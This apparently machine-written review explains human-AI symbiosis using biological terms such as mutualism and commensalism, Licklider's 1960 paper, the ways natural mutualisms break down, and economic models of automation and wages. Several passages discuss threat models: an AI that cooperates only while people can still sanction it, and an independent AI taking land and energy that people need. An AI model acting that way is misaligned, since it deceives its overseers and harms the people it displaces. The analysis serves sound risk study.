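# Human-AI symbiosis: how long people and AI systems will need each other, and what follows if AI no longer needs people

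## What symbiosis, mutualism and commensalism mean between people and machines

Human-AI symbiosis is the close and lasting association between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At present, each side depends on the other. People use AI to write, search, program and plan. AI systems run on chips and electricity that people supply, and they learned much of what they can do from text and images that people made. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) describes a similar exchange, in which people rely on AI for memory, prediction and coordination, and AI relies on people and their institutions for data and energy.

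AI needs people today. If it stops needing them, cooperation might continue for some other reason. People might go on benefiting from AI while giving it nothing, as a remora benefits from the shark that carries it. They might also end up worse off than before AI existed. Biologists have names for such outcomes, and writers on AI have borrowed the names, though not always with the same meanings.

### Gains and losses

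In biology, symbiosis means that two different kinds of organism live in close, lasting association, whether or not both benefit. In everyday English, people usually use the word for partnerships that benefit both sides. Biologists call that kind mutualism and distinguish it from other relationships by what each party gains or loses. The examples of mutualism, commensalism and parasitism below come from the encyclopedia article *Symbiosis* (Cheam and Nishiguchi, 2024).

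| Relationship | One party | The other party | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | gains | gains | Fig wasps pollinate fig trees and raise their young in the figs |
| Commensalism | gains | unaffected | Amazonian frogs lay their eggs in the fruit capsules of the Brazil nut tree |
| Parasitism | gains | loses | Varroa mites feed on honeybees |
| Amensalism | loses | unaffected | Weevils live on shrubs that ibex browse |
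| Neutralism | unaffected | unaffected | A tarantula and a cactus share a desert (an approximation) |

Amensalism, the least familiar of these relationships, harms the weaker party without benefiting the stronger, and it requires no hostility. *Asymmetrical Interactions between Ungulates and Phytophagous Insects* (2002) reports a field experiment in which shrubs that wild hoofed mammals could not reach produced more than four times as many weevils as shrubs they could. The mammals ate the weevils' food and swallowed some of the weevils with it, but they would have browsed the same shrubs if there had been no weevils.

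Neutralism is nearly impossible to prove because nobody can rule out every small effect, and commensalism raises the same problem for one of the two species. Mathis and Bronstein (2020), in *Our Current Understanding of Commensalism*, define it as a benefit to one species with no net effect on the other, which allows for small costs and benefits that cancel out. They found that ecologists often mention commensalism but study it surprisingly little. Some cases persist over evolutionary time, while others arise occasionally in relationships that are usually mutualistic or antagonistic.

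The vocabulary dates from the 1870s. In *Animal Parasites and Messmates* (English edition, 1876), the zoologist Pierre-Joseph van Beneden complained that naturalists were calling too many animals parasites. He used the term messmates (*commensaux* in French) for animals that share another animal's food without living at its expense. A messmate wants only "a home or his friend's superfluities". He proposed the name mutualists for animals that do each other services.

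Van Beneden admitted that the limits of commensalism were hard to fix, and one of his own cases shows why. The fierasfer is a slender fish that lives inside sea cucumbers and takes a share of what they swallow. He listed it among the messmates, but that classification depended on whether the fish harmed its host, which earlier observers had not checked. Another zoologist, Carl Semper, had opened the stomachs of some of these fish and found remains of the host's breathing organs. Van Beneden wrote that unless the fish had swallowed them by accident, it belonged with the parasites.

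The botanist Anton de Bary introduced the word symbiosis to biology in an 1878 lecture. He defined it as the living together of "differently named organisms" and gave parasitism as its best-known example (Oulhen, Schulz and Carrier, 2016, *English translation of Heinrich Anton de Bary's 1878 speech*). Oulhen and colleagues note that another botanist, Albert Bernhard Frank, had used the term *symbiotismus* a year earlier. Biologists then argued for well over a century about whether symbiosis should mean only mutualism. According to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, the argument is over and current textbooks use the broad sense.

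The narrow sense of symbiosis has lasted longer in writing about machines. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) objects that earlier work on symbiosis between natural and artificial systems typically considered only the mutually beneficial kind. Its game-theoretic model of a person working with a language model also allows for parasitism, in which the language model feeds on the information available to it and the person loses the ability to work effectively without it. This is a theoretical possibility, and the game-theoretic model has not yet been calibrated against real users, but it is a good reason to keep symbiosis as the neutral term and to say mutualism when both sides gain.

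### Better off than what?

A party gains from a relationship if it does better than it would in some other situation. Whether the relationship counts as mutualism or commensalism can therefore depend on which situation is used for comparison.

In a mutualism, each party does better than it would if the other did not exist, which is called the no-interaction baseline. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this baseline to people and AI. For people, it is their situation before AI, when they had all resources to themselves. For AI, it is what AI could achieve with all the resources and no contribution from people. AI would not exist if people had not built it, so any relationship would count as a gain for AI if the baseline included its origins. Mohseni therefore compares only production, asking how much AI as it stands could still do without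 what people contribute.

In Mohseni's worked cases, human well-being is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of all resources that people hold and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands, with *s* = 1 before AI. People hold everything before AI, so *x* = 1 and the human baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, then *s* = 10 and people reach 0.63 again with *x* = 0.1. They could give up nine-tenths of the world's resources and be as well off as before, and any share above a tenth would be a gain. If AI only doubles productivity, they need half. The baseline measures only whether people are better off with AI than without it. Mohseni does not present it as a standard of fairness, and plenty of people would think a tenth is an unfair share.

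To apply these terms to a machine, we also have to decide what counts as a gain for it. Biologists measure gains in fitness, which is roughly success in leaving descendants. Mohseni uses payoff, meaning how far each party achieves the goals its behavior reveals, and makes no claim about what goes on inside an AI system. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party in the relationship is whoever controls it.

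One could instead ask what would happen if the partner vanished tomorrow. The answer can be different, because partners adapt to each other. In *Understanding mutualism when there is adaptation to the partner*, the ecologists de Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann (2005) use the term "proximate response" for the short-term effect of adding or removing a partner, before any adaptation. They show that the size of the benefit depends on whether one takes adaptation into account.

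Suppose a doctor reads 90 scans in 100 correctly before AI arrives. Years later, the doctor's skills have faded, and they read 88 correctly with AI's help but would manage only 75 without it. Removing the AI would therefore lead to 13 more misread scans in 100. Yet against the no-interaction baseline, the doctor reads 2 fewer scans correctly than if AI had never arrived. A person can thus depend heavily on a partner that has done them no good, and surveys that ask people how they would cope without AI are not enough on their own to distinguish dependence from benefit.

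Bargaining theory uses another benchmark, the disagreement point, which is how well a party would do if bargaining broke down. It can be lower than the no-interaction baseline because the other party still exists and can do damage.

### Gaining from a partner and needing one

Biologists call a relationship obligate for a partner that cannot survive or complete its life cycle without the other, and facultative for one that benefits but can manage alone. The relationship between the fig tree and its wasp is obligate for both, since only the wasp pollinates the tree and the wasp has nowhere else to lay its eggs.

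Cheam and Nishiguchi also describe a looser partnership between seagrasses and certain clams. Organic matter that collects in seagrass beds decays into sulfide, which is toxic to the grass. Bacteria inside the clams consume the sulfide, and the grass releases oxygen that the clams use. Each can survive without the other, but in polluted water one species of seagrass copes by itself while its clam is vulnerable without the grass. The same partnership can therefore be optional in one place and nearly necessary for one of the partners in another.

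Dependence can also run one way from the start. In a lichen, a fungus grows around algal cells and lives on the sugars they make from light. De Bary observed that the alga can usually live alone, while the fungus soon dies if it finds no alga. He also noticed that the fungus makes up most of the lichen's bulk and the alga perhaps a tenth or less. The fungus therefore looks like the host, even though it is the partner that needs the other. Size and apparent control are poor guides to dependence, which also matters when the parties are a data center and the crew that maintains it.

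Partners' need for each other can also change over time. *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* describes how some species come to depend on a partner, while others remain autonomous or regain autonomy after a period of dependence. It also notes that biologists have not yet properly studied asymmetry between partners. How partnerships break down when one side no longer needs the other is a separate subject.

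Benefiting from a partner is therefore different from needing it, and a commensal may depend on a host that gains nothing in return. The Amazonian frogs need the Brazil nut tree to complete their life cycle, but the tree does not need them for anything. If AI came to need nothing from people, and people went on living well from what AI produced, people would be the commensal, as the frogs are, benefiting from AI without affecting it.

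For people to benefit through commensalism, AI must be unaffected, so people could live only on what AI would not otherwise use. In Mohseni's model this cannot happen with an independent AI that does not care about people, because the AI could use any resources people hold for its own goals. By the definitions in the table, people who lived well on those resources would be parasites. This conclusion depends on the assumption that AI always has a use for more. If AI had a use for only a limited amount, or if people's benefits were a by-product of things AI did anyway, true commensalism would be possible.

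In nature, organisms often benefit from the by-products of others. In metabiosis, a type of commensalism, one organism makes the surroundings suitable for another. For example, the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* produces lactic acid in souring milk, and the acidity lets other bacteria thrive. People who lived on knowledge that AI had discovered for its own purposes would be in a similar position, at least for benefits that AI could share without giving anything up. The comparison fits food and land less well, because AI might have to give up some of its own resources to provide them.

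An AI that did care about people would also be hard to classify. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include human well-being as people understand it. An aligned AI achieves more of its own goals when people do well, so Mohseni calls the relationship a "care mutualism", even if people contribute nothing to production. Someone looking only at production would call it commensal. Both descriptions can be true, provided the speaker says which kind of gain they mean.

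### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave one of the earliest accounts, perhaps the earliest, of people and computers passing through stages of dependence. He began with the fig tree and its wasp, which depend on each other because the tree cannot reproduce without the insect and the insect cannot eat without the tree. He therefore used "symbiosis" to mean an obligate mutualism. He wrote that no such partnership yet existed between people and computers.

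Licklider took the phrase "mechanically extended man" from J. D. North to describe the systems that did exist. In such a system, the human operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machinery extends first the arm and later the eye. Licklider wrote that the system contains only one organism, the human, and that everything else is there to help him.

In some large computer-centered systems, Licklider saw the reverse. Engineers had set out to automate everything and had kept people on for the functions they could not automate. The people who remained were "there more to help than to be helped". He suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines", and he did not count them as symbiotic. Such a machine needs its operators only to fill gaps in its own abilities, and each advance in engineering may close one of those gaps.

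Licklider placed symbiosis between using machines to extend a person's abilities and artificial intelligence. To find out where a partnership would help, he recorded his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, converting figures into comparable form and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, he saw the relations in them immediately. He acknowledged that the exercise proves little about anyone else, since he was both the investigator and the only subject. But it led him to a division of labor in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. People would also handle very improbable situations for which no program had been written.

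Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and making similar errors. Licklider thought it sensible to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He expected a fairly long interim first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980, which left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," Licklider wrote, and he expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human history. In 1980 people were still doing the military thinking. Licklider's range has not been proved wrong, but it is too wide to be much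 of a forecast.

The partnership Licklider described was less equal than later readers have made it sound. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the machine in his scheme as a co-equal partner. It contrasts this with the views of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw the computer as one component in a system for raising human capability, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants AI to be a "supertool". But Licklider had people setting the goals, "at least in the early years", and he gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognizing what was relevant. His symbiosis was close and productive, but equal only in that neither side could do the work alone.

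Licklider observed in the paper that any man-made system is in one sense meant to help people outside it, whatever happens to the operators inside. This bears directly on commensalism, because automation can remove every operator and still serve the people outside. His account ends with machines thinking alone, and he did not ask who would then provide for those people, or why.

### The stages of dependence

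Licklider's sequence covered only thinking. A fuller one has to cover everything AI needs and include a way to measure its dependence on people. Mohseni measures AI's independence as the fraction of its full output that it could produce without any human contribution, where 0 means complete dependence and 1 means none. People's dependence on AI is a separate quantity and can move in a different direction. Together, the two quantities give four stages.

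1. **AI wholly dependent on people.** AI can do almost nothing without human operators, and people can manage without AI. The computers of 1960 were in this position.
2. **Mutual dependence.** AI still needs people for much of its output, and people have come to need AI for things they can no longer easily do without it.
3. **People dependent on an AI that needs them less and less.** AI's independence rises while people's reliance on AI stays high or grows. Humanly extended machines belong here, with people filling a shrinking set of gaps.
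4. **AI independent.** AI could produce its full output if no person contributed anything.

This order is not inevitable. New tasks for people might keep appearing as fast as AI takes over old ones, and Mohseni acknowledges that AI might then continue to depend on people. A society could also stop at one stage or return to an earlier one, though returning would involve some loss.

Two developments would have to happen before AI reached the last stage, and they may come years apart. The economic one is that AI becomes able to do all the work that people do. The physical one is that robots become able to do all the physical work in the supply chain for computing, including making chips, power plants and the machines that produce them. Progress on the physical side is called closure, the fraction of its own parts, materials, energy and maintenance that an industrial system can supply for itself.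 AI could surpass every scientist and manager while still relying on miners, electricians and technicians in chip factories. Robots could also conceivably run the factories while human judgment still added something useful, though this possibility is discussed less often.

An estimate of AI's independence from people means little unless it states the period it covers. If every person stopped work tonight, a well-automated data center might run at nearly full output for days. A decade later it would produce nothing, because its parts would have worn out and nobody would have made new ones.

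Several relationships could follow the last stage. People might benefit without affecting AI, which is commensalism. AI might give up something to benefit people because its goals included their welfare. It might simply leave people alone, which is neutralism. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had before AI, although those who had lost old skills in the meantime would find the return harder than this baseline suggests. Or AI might take over land, energy and materials that people need. People would then be worse off than before AI, like the weevils on the ibex's shrub, while AI would be no better off than if people had never existed.

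## How partnerships in nature last, break down or merge

If AI stopped needing people, the mutualism between them would turn into some other relationship. Biologists have studied many such changes in nature, most by reconstructing them from the family trees of living species and a few by watching them happen in fields and laboratories.

### How mutualisms end

In 2006, the evolutionary biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms described three ways mutualism can end. One partner can become a parasite, one can abandon the other and live on its own, or one or both can die out. Extinction is a particular danger for species that cannot live apart.

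Mutualist bacteria seem to have rarely become parasites, although in theory the shift should be common. A root bacterium that takes sugar from a plant and supplies nothing in return saves energy, so its descendants ought to spread. In *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, Sachs, Skophammer and Regus looked for such shifts on a family tree of 350 bacterial species. They classified each living species as free-living, commensal, mutualist or parasitic, then inferred how its ancestors had probably lived. Of the 72 changes they counted, only two led out of mutualism, one to parasitism and one back to living alone.

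Mutualism may really be that robust, or bacteria that turned on their hosts may have soon died out, leaving no living species for the tree to include. Sachs and colleagues leave both explanations open and call the count preliminary because the tree covers so few of the world's bacteria. They also looked closely at 14 well-studied partnerships and found breakdowns in four. In all four, the bacteria had abandoned their hosts and belonged to groups that already spent part of their lives outside a host. *The evolution of mutualistic dependence* likewise finds evidence that less dependent partners return to living independently more often.

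Most plants supply carbon to arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live in their roots and bring them phosphorus from the soil. Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the history of this partnership across 3,736 species of seed plant in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*. The partnership goes back more than 350 million years, and plants have lost it about 25 times. The losses lasted only where plants had another way to get nutrients. Some had formed partnerships with other fungi or with nitrogen-fixing bacteria, and others had evolved their own methods, such as trapping insects or growing dense clusters of fine roots. A few plants have neither the fungus nor a substitute, but all of these lineages arose within the past 30 million years, which suggests that plants do not stay in that condition for long.

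A species can lose a partner before it has a substitute. *Brocchinia*, a genus related to the pineapple, apparently lost its fungi when it became carnivorous, according to *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*. But in the plant order that includes the Venus flytrap, a remote ancestor lost the partnership long before any of its descendants trapped insects. The genes for the partnership are hard to restore, so those descendants had to find another way to feed themselves.

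A partnership can also decay within decades. Clover gets nitrogen from rhizobia, bacteria that live in small swellings on its roots, called nodules, and convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. At a research station in Michigan, scientists have fertilized six plots with nitrogen since 1989 and left six neighboring plots unfertilized. For *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (2026), Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues took soil from all twelve plots after 33 years and added it to pots of clover seedlings that had no other source of nitrogen. Clover's main partner was about a third as common in soil from the fertilized plots as in soil from the unfertilized ones. In the nodules that formed from the fertilized soil, a set of genes that makes rhizobia poor partners was more than 28 times as common. With no fertilizer to make up for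 this, the clover grew less well. The researchers attribute about half of the loss to the scarcity of good partners and half to the lower quality of those that remained.

Partners that need each other to survive sometimes become independent. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that relied on each other for amino acids. Their mutualism broke down when experimenters exposed them to stresses that threatened both partners. When a partnership limits how far either side can adapt, becoming independent may be the best response to a crisis.

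### Does mutualism turn into commensalism?

Sachs and colleagues found no change from mutualism to commensalism, or the reverse, on the bacterial family tree. But they could not determine the direction of 13 changes, and they had sampled many groups thinly. Their finding is a reason not to assume that such changes are common, but it does not show that they cannot happen.

Temporary shifts are easier to find. Hoeksema and Bruna (2015), in *Context-dependent outcomes of mutualistic interactions*, describe how the same two species can be strong mutualists in one place or season and commensals, or even parasite and host, in another. Such shifts make strict commensalism even harder to prove because, as Mathis and Bronstein put it, it lies at the center of the continuum between positive and negative outcomes. A guest that reduced its host's offspring by 1 percent would probably look harmless in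 most field studies, but over enough generations natural selection could favor hosts that kept the guest out.

### Partner choice and sanctions

In most mutualisms, some partners could gain by giving less. Biologists explain why they keep cooperating mainly by two mechanisms, partner choice and sanctions. In partner choice, an organism associates with good partners and avoids bad ones. With sanctions, it reduces what a partner receives after that partner performs badly. Sachs and colleagues use "partner choice" for both. Plants do neither deliberately, and the terms describe only the effects of their physiology.

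Some of the best evidence comes from a 2003 experiment on soybeans and their rhizobia. To get bacteria that cheated but were otherwise identical to those that cooperated, the researchers surrounded some roots with argon and oxygen, leaving only traces of nitrogen, which cut nitrogen fixation to about 1 percent of normal. Other roots received the usual mixture of nitrogen and oxygen. Both treatments used the same bacterial strain, so genetic differences could not explain the results.

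The researchers tried this on whole plants, on halves of a single root system and on individual nodules. In all three cases, the reproductive success of the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen fell by about half. Within 48 hours, the idle nodules contained less oxygen and their walls let less through. The plant controls that flow, so it probably punished the bacteria by cutting their oxygen supply. A shortage of nitrogen might instead have limited the bacteria's growth, but the researchers calculated that even 1 percent of normal fixation would have let them quadruple in number during the ten-day test on single nodules.

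The plant can do this because bacteria inside a nodule depend on it for oxygen and food. Mohseni generalizes this, arguing that partner choice and sanctions both require leverage, the ability to withhold something the partner needs. According to later work on peas, whoever withholds it must also be able to withstand the consequences.

*Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* found that peas could not tell nitrogen-fixing bacteria from non-fixing ones before nodules formed. Peas instead rely on sanctions, which affect a mediocre strain only if the plant has a better one elsewhere on its roots. In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Underwood and Poole (2026) gave peas a good strain and a mediocre one in ratios from 9:1 to 1:9. The more nodules the mediocre strain occupied, the larger those nodules grew, though they never quite reached the size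 of the good strain's. A plant that gets most of its nitrogen from poor partners cannot punish them severely without running short of nitrogen.

By contrast, Kiers (2006) found that plants imposed more severe sanctions when they had another source of nitrogen, in this case added nitrate, which they can absorb directly. Leverage therefore depends on what alternatives each side has. People would have this kind of leverage over AI only if AI needed what they withheld and they could manage without what AI gives them in return.

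Sanctions also have to reach the right target. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, examined nodules that contained both a nitrogen-fixing and a non-fixing strain. The plant cut supplies to the whole nodule, so the fixing strain was penalised along with the non-fixing one.

Some cooperation does not need leverage. Bacteria that pass only from parent to offspring do well when their host has many offspring, so harming the host usually harms them too. Biologists call this partner fidelity feedback. Some strains of *Wolbachia* are exceptions. Insects inherit them from their mothers, and the strains spread by skewing the insects' broods toward daughters. By-products can also sustain cooperation. Bacteria on fungus-farming ants make antibiotics that protect the ants' gardens and probably also help the bacteria against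 their own competitors. Sachs and colleagues think this is likely to be a by-product but know of no demonstrated case.

If an AI needed nothing from people, they could not sanction it by withholding their help. Any cooperation would have to rest on something else, such as shared success or benefits that one side produces as a by-product of pursuing its own ends.

### Very unequal partners

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes have moved to the cell nucleus, and Mohseni notes that this put the host in control. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes, while the nucleus holds the genes for more than a thousand proteins that they use.

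Other bacteria have partly merged with their hosts. Once they pass only from a host to its offspring, they lose genes, have little chance of picking up new ones and eventually cannot live anywhere else, though their place in the host may be secure. Sachs and colleagues call this symbiont capture and describe it as often irreversible. They think hosts mostly drive it, since hosts gain the most.

Mitochondria have a secure place in the cell only while their host needs them. In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria, though its ancestors did. Many organisms that live without oxygen still keep a remnant of the mitochondrion because it helps to build iron-sulfur clusters, small components that many proteins need. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had picked up bacterial genes that could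 do this job elsewhere in the cell, and they could also get enough energy without mitochondria. Their lineage then lost the mitochondrion entirely. This is a very rare exception to a partnership that has lasted for well over a billion years in other lineages, despite great inequality between the partners.

Domestication is another unequal mutualism, in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Biologists measure fitness by counting descendants, and by that measure domesticated animals have done extremely well. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time. But fitness doesn't measure their quality of life, and a meat chicken on an industrial farm typically lives for about six weeks. If AI kept a large human population for its own purposes, a biologist could call the relationship a mutualism even if the people were miserable. The arrangement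 isn't permanent either. The number of working horses, for example, fell after engines arrived.

House mice are closer to commensals. Fossil teeth show that they lived in the settlements of hunter-gatherers in the eastern Mediterranean about 15,000 years ago, thousands of years before farming. When people there moved around more, a wild species of mouse again became more common relative to house mice. The house mice depended on people staying put but could not influence whether they did. Mice have flourished for most of the time since, even though people have often tried to kill them, because they breed quickly and are hard to find. People could not count on either advantage against a highly capable AI.

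Sparrows also live off human settlements and fields. In 1958 the Chinese government decided that they ate too much grain and organized the public to kill them. Insect pests then multiplied, and in 1960 the government took sparrows off its list of pests, since the birds had been more useful than officials believed. An animal that lives off a host is at risk from the host's mistakes as well as from real conflicts of interest.

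### Merger

Two partners can also become one organism, a process biologists call symbiogenesis. The standard example is the cell with its mitochondria. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports on a working group that met on September 17–18, 2026 to consider whether the idea could apply to people and machines. James Evans of the University of Chicago, one of the organizers, describes an AI that "in some sense becomes part of us" and is more than a tool alongside people. The group plans a position paper, and members are seeking money for research on "centaur" systems that combine human and machine intelligence. Two of the four organizers work at Google, which paid for part of the meeting. So far, symbiogenesis is a suggested way of thinking about AI, and there are no findings yet that test it.

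In 2025, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become a new evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole.

Even after a merger, one side may stop needing the other. The parts of a single organism share its fate, but they don't necessarily depend on each other equally. Sachs and colleagues say that symbiont capture may count as a major evolutionary transition, in which partners lose the ability to reproduce separately, but that often only the symbiont loses it. A merger between people and AI could therefore leave people unable to live without AI, while AI could still replace them. At present, people can reproduce without AI, and AI cannot make its own chips or power plants without people. If both were reversed, people would be in the position of the captured symbiont.

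### Where the analogy is weak

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in 2025 that the development of AI is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Natural selection has no foresight, whereas people design AI systems, copy the ones they want and retire the rest. Developers can select for docility and obedience, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Their argument is therefore reassuring only while people control which systems survive and developers choose well, which a company may fail to do if it selects for what sells.

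Copying also lets AI models change faster than bacteria. A mutation takes many generations to spread through a bacterial population, while a developer can replace every copy of a model in a single update. A partnership with AI could therefore break down, or be repaired, faster than any in the clover plots. Figures such as two changes in 72, or 25 losses in 350 million years, can't be used as odds for AI. The lesson about substitutes applies better, because it depends on what each side can do without, not on how either side came to exist.

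Planning is probably the largest difference between these partnerships and one between people and AI. A root bacterium cannot plan to fix nitrogen only until the plant loses the ability to punish it by restricting its oxygen. An AI that could plan might cooperate only as long as people were able to punish it, so its good behavior up to then would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. People can also plan. The clover in Michigan could not keep its good partners in reserve for a year when there was no fertilizer, but a society can pay to keep skills and equipment it does not currently need.

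## When machines stop complementing human labor: the economic models

Plants that lost their root fungi stayed without them only where they had another way to get nutrients. Economists who study automation similarly ask what happens to wages once employers have another way to get work done. Their models treat AI as equipment that people own, with no goals of its own, so the models show when the owners of machines would stop needing human labor.

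### Complement and substitute at once

The marginal product of an hour's work is the extra output it adds, which is what the hour is worth to an employer. In a competitive labor market, wages tend to settle at that level. A machine complements labor if adding more such machines raises labor's marginal product. It substitutes for labor if an employer can use it to do a person's job.

The same machine can both replace human labor and complement it. Suppose a translator spends half of each day drafting and half checking, and finishes ten documents. If a machine takes over the drafting, the translator can check all day and finish twenty. If the machine later learns to check equally well, the translator adds no more than another machine would.

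The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs are gross complements, and a fixed amount of one caps output no matter how much of the other is added. If it is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and output can keep growing even if only one of them increases. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts today's elasticity between capital and labor at no higher than 1.

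That figure describes the whole economy, while *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the individual tasks within it. Within any one task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Different tasks are strong complements because the product needs all of them. Most of the models below share this structure and differ mainly in what happens when few tasks are left for people.

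### Hanson's two phases

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) is an early attempt to explain how machines could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. It begins with a standard production function:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labor, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including buildings, factories and education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. Hanson sets labor's exponent at 0.25, other capital's at 0.5 and computers' at 0.02. They add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 70 percent. The sum is less than 1 to account for land and anything else in fixed supply.

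Ordinary computers complement labor in this equation because a larger *M* raises the marginal product of *L*. Hanson also lets machines substitute for people by splitting *L* into human work, *H*, and the work of machines that can take a person's place, *U*, so that *L* = *H* + *U*.

An investor who buys a computer needs to earn enough to cover interest on the price and the computer's fall in price. Prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. With interest at 10 percent, a $200,000 machine must therefore earn about $90,000 a year. If it can do the work of someone who earns $50,000, nobody buys it. Two years later it costs $100,000 and needs to earn only about $45,000 a year, so it is a good investment.

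Until that point, *U* is zero and the wage is α*Y*/*H*, so it rises with output per person. Afterwards, investors keep building machine workers until the wage falls to the yearly cost of owning one. If interest rates stay constant, wages then halve every two years along with computer prices.

Hanson derives the growth rate of output from the same equations:

growth = (*a* + α*h* + γ*c*) / (1 − β − γ)

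The rates in the numerator are general technical progress *a* (1 percent a year), human population growth *h* (1.5 percent) and the fall in computer prices *c* (34.7 percent). The denominator accounts for reinvestment, since part of any extra output becomes capital that produces more output. Before machine intelligence, the formula gives (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48, or 4.3 percent. Once machines can do any job, labor gets cheaper along with computers, so its 0.25 moves from α to γ. The formula then gives (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23, or 45 percent.

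| | Before machine intelligence | After | After, if human-only services keep a 5 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of human labor | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Exponent of computers | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% | about 31% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Wages | Rise with output per person | Halve every two years | Rise with output per person |

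In the middle case, output grows by 45 percent a year while the combined number of human and machine workers grows by about 80 percent. Buildings and equipment grow only as fast as output, so each worker has less to work with each year. In the last column, people want some services that only other people can provide, and that demand is enough to keep wages rising while the economy doubles every 27 months.

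Automation in this simple version happens all at once. In a more realistic version, Hanson ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than machines, and machines first take over the jobs where people's advantage is smallest. The wage equals what a machine earns multiplied by people's advantage in the job at the boundary between human and machine work. If that advantage has an upper limit across jobs, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If it keeps growing quickly enough from job to job, wages can rise forever. Machines can also take over many jobs quickly. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years.

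Hanson meant the growth figures to be conservative, and in some respects they are, since the model assumes that technical progress does not speed up as the economy grows. Other assumptions raise the figures. The model assumes that machines take no time to build and never wear out, that nobody invents new kinds of jobs, and that a machine worker costs the same as a computer. A robot that does physical work also needs motors and joints, which may not halve in price every two years. Hanson cited a projection from past growth, with wide uncertainty, that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, but no such speedup has happened yet.

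In a similar model, Trammell and Korinek show that even if computers don't get cheaper, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying a machine that can do all of a person's work, however expensive it is. Whether wages then fall depends on how fast such machines improve compared with productivity in general. If capital's exponent is one-third, wages fall when the machines improve more than three times as fast. Hanson's rates of 35 percent for the machines and 1 percent for general productivity are far past that point, but AI might also speed up general productivity.

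### When the difficult tasks run out

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) mainly examines whether people's advantage over machines has a limit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. The model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises exponentially, and only people can do the rest.

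Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Capital *K* is spread across those tasks and labor *L* across the rest, and a unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labor. Labor stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labor, or *K*/Φ > *L*/(1 − Φ).

Further automation affects wages in two ways. It puts plentiful capital to use in more tasks, which raises output and makes labor more valuable (the productivity effect). It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker less valuable (the displacement effect). Wages rise at first because the productivity effect is larger, but they fall once the displacement effect overtakes it. Eventually so many people compete for the remaining tasks that some go back to work that machines can do, and a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital.

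This can happen well before machines can do everything. If there is as much capital as labor, it happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital, it happens when they can do ten-elevenths. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labor and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and soon afterward drop by about 85 percent. Until shortly before the drop, workers in that economy would have good reason to think that automation was good for wages.

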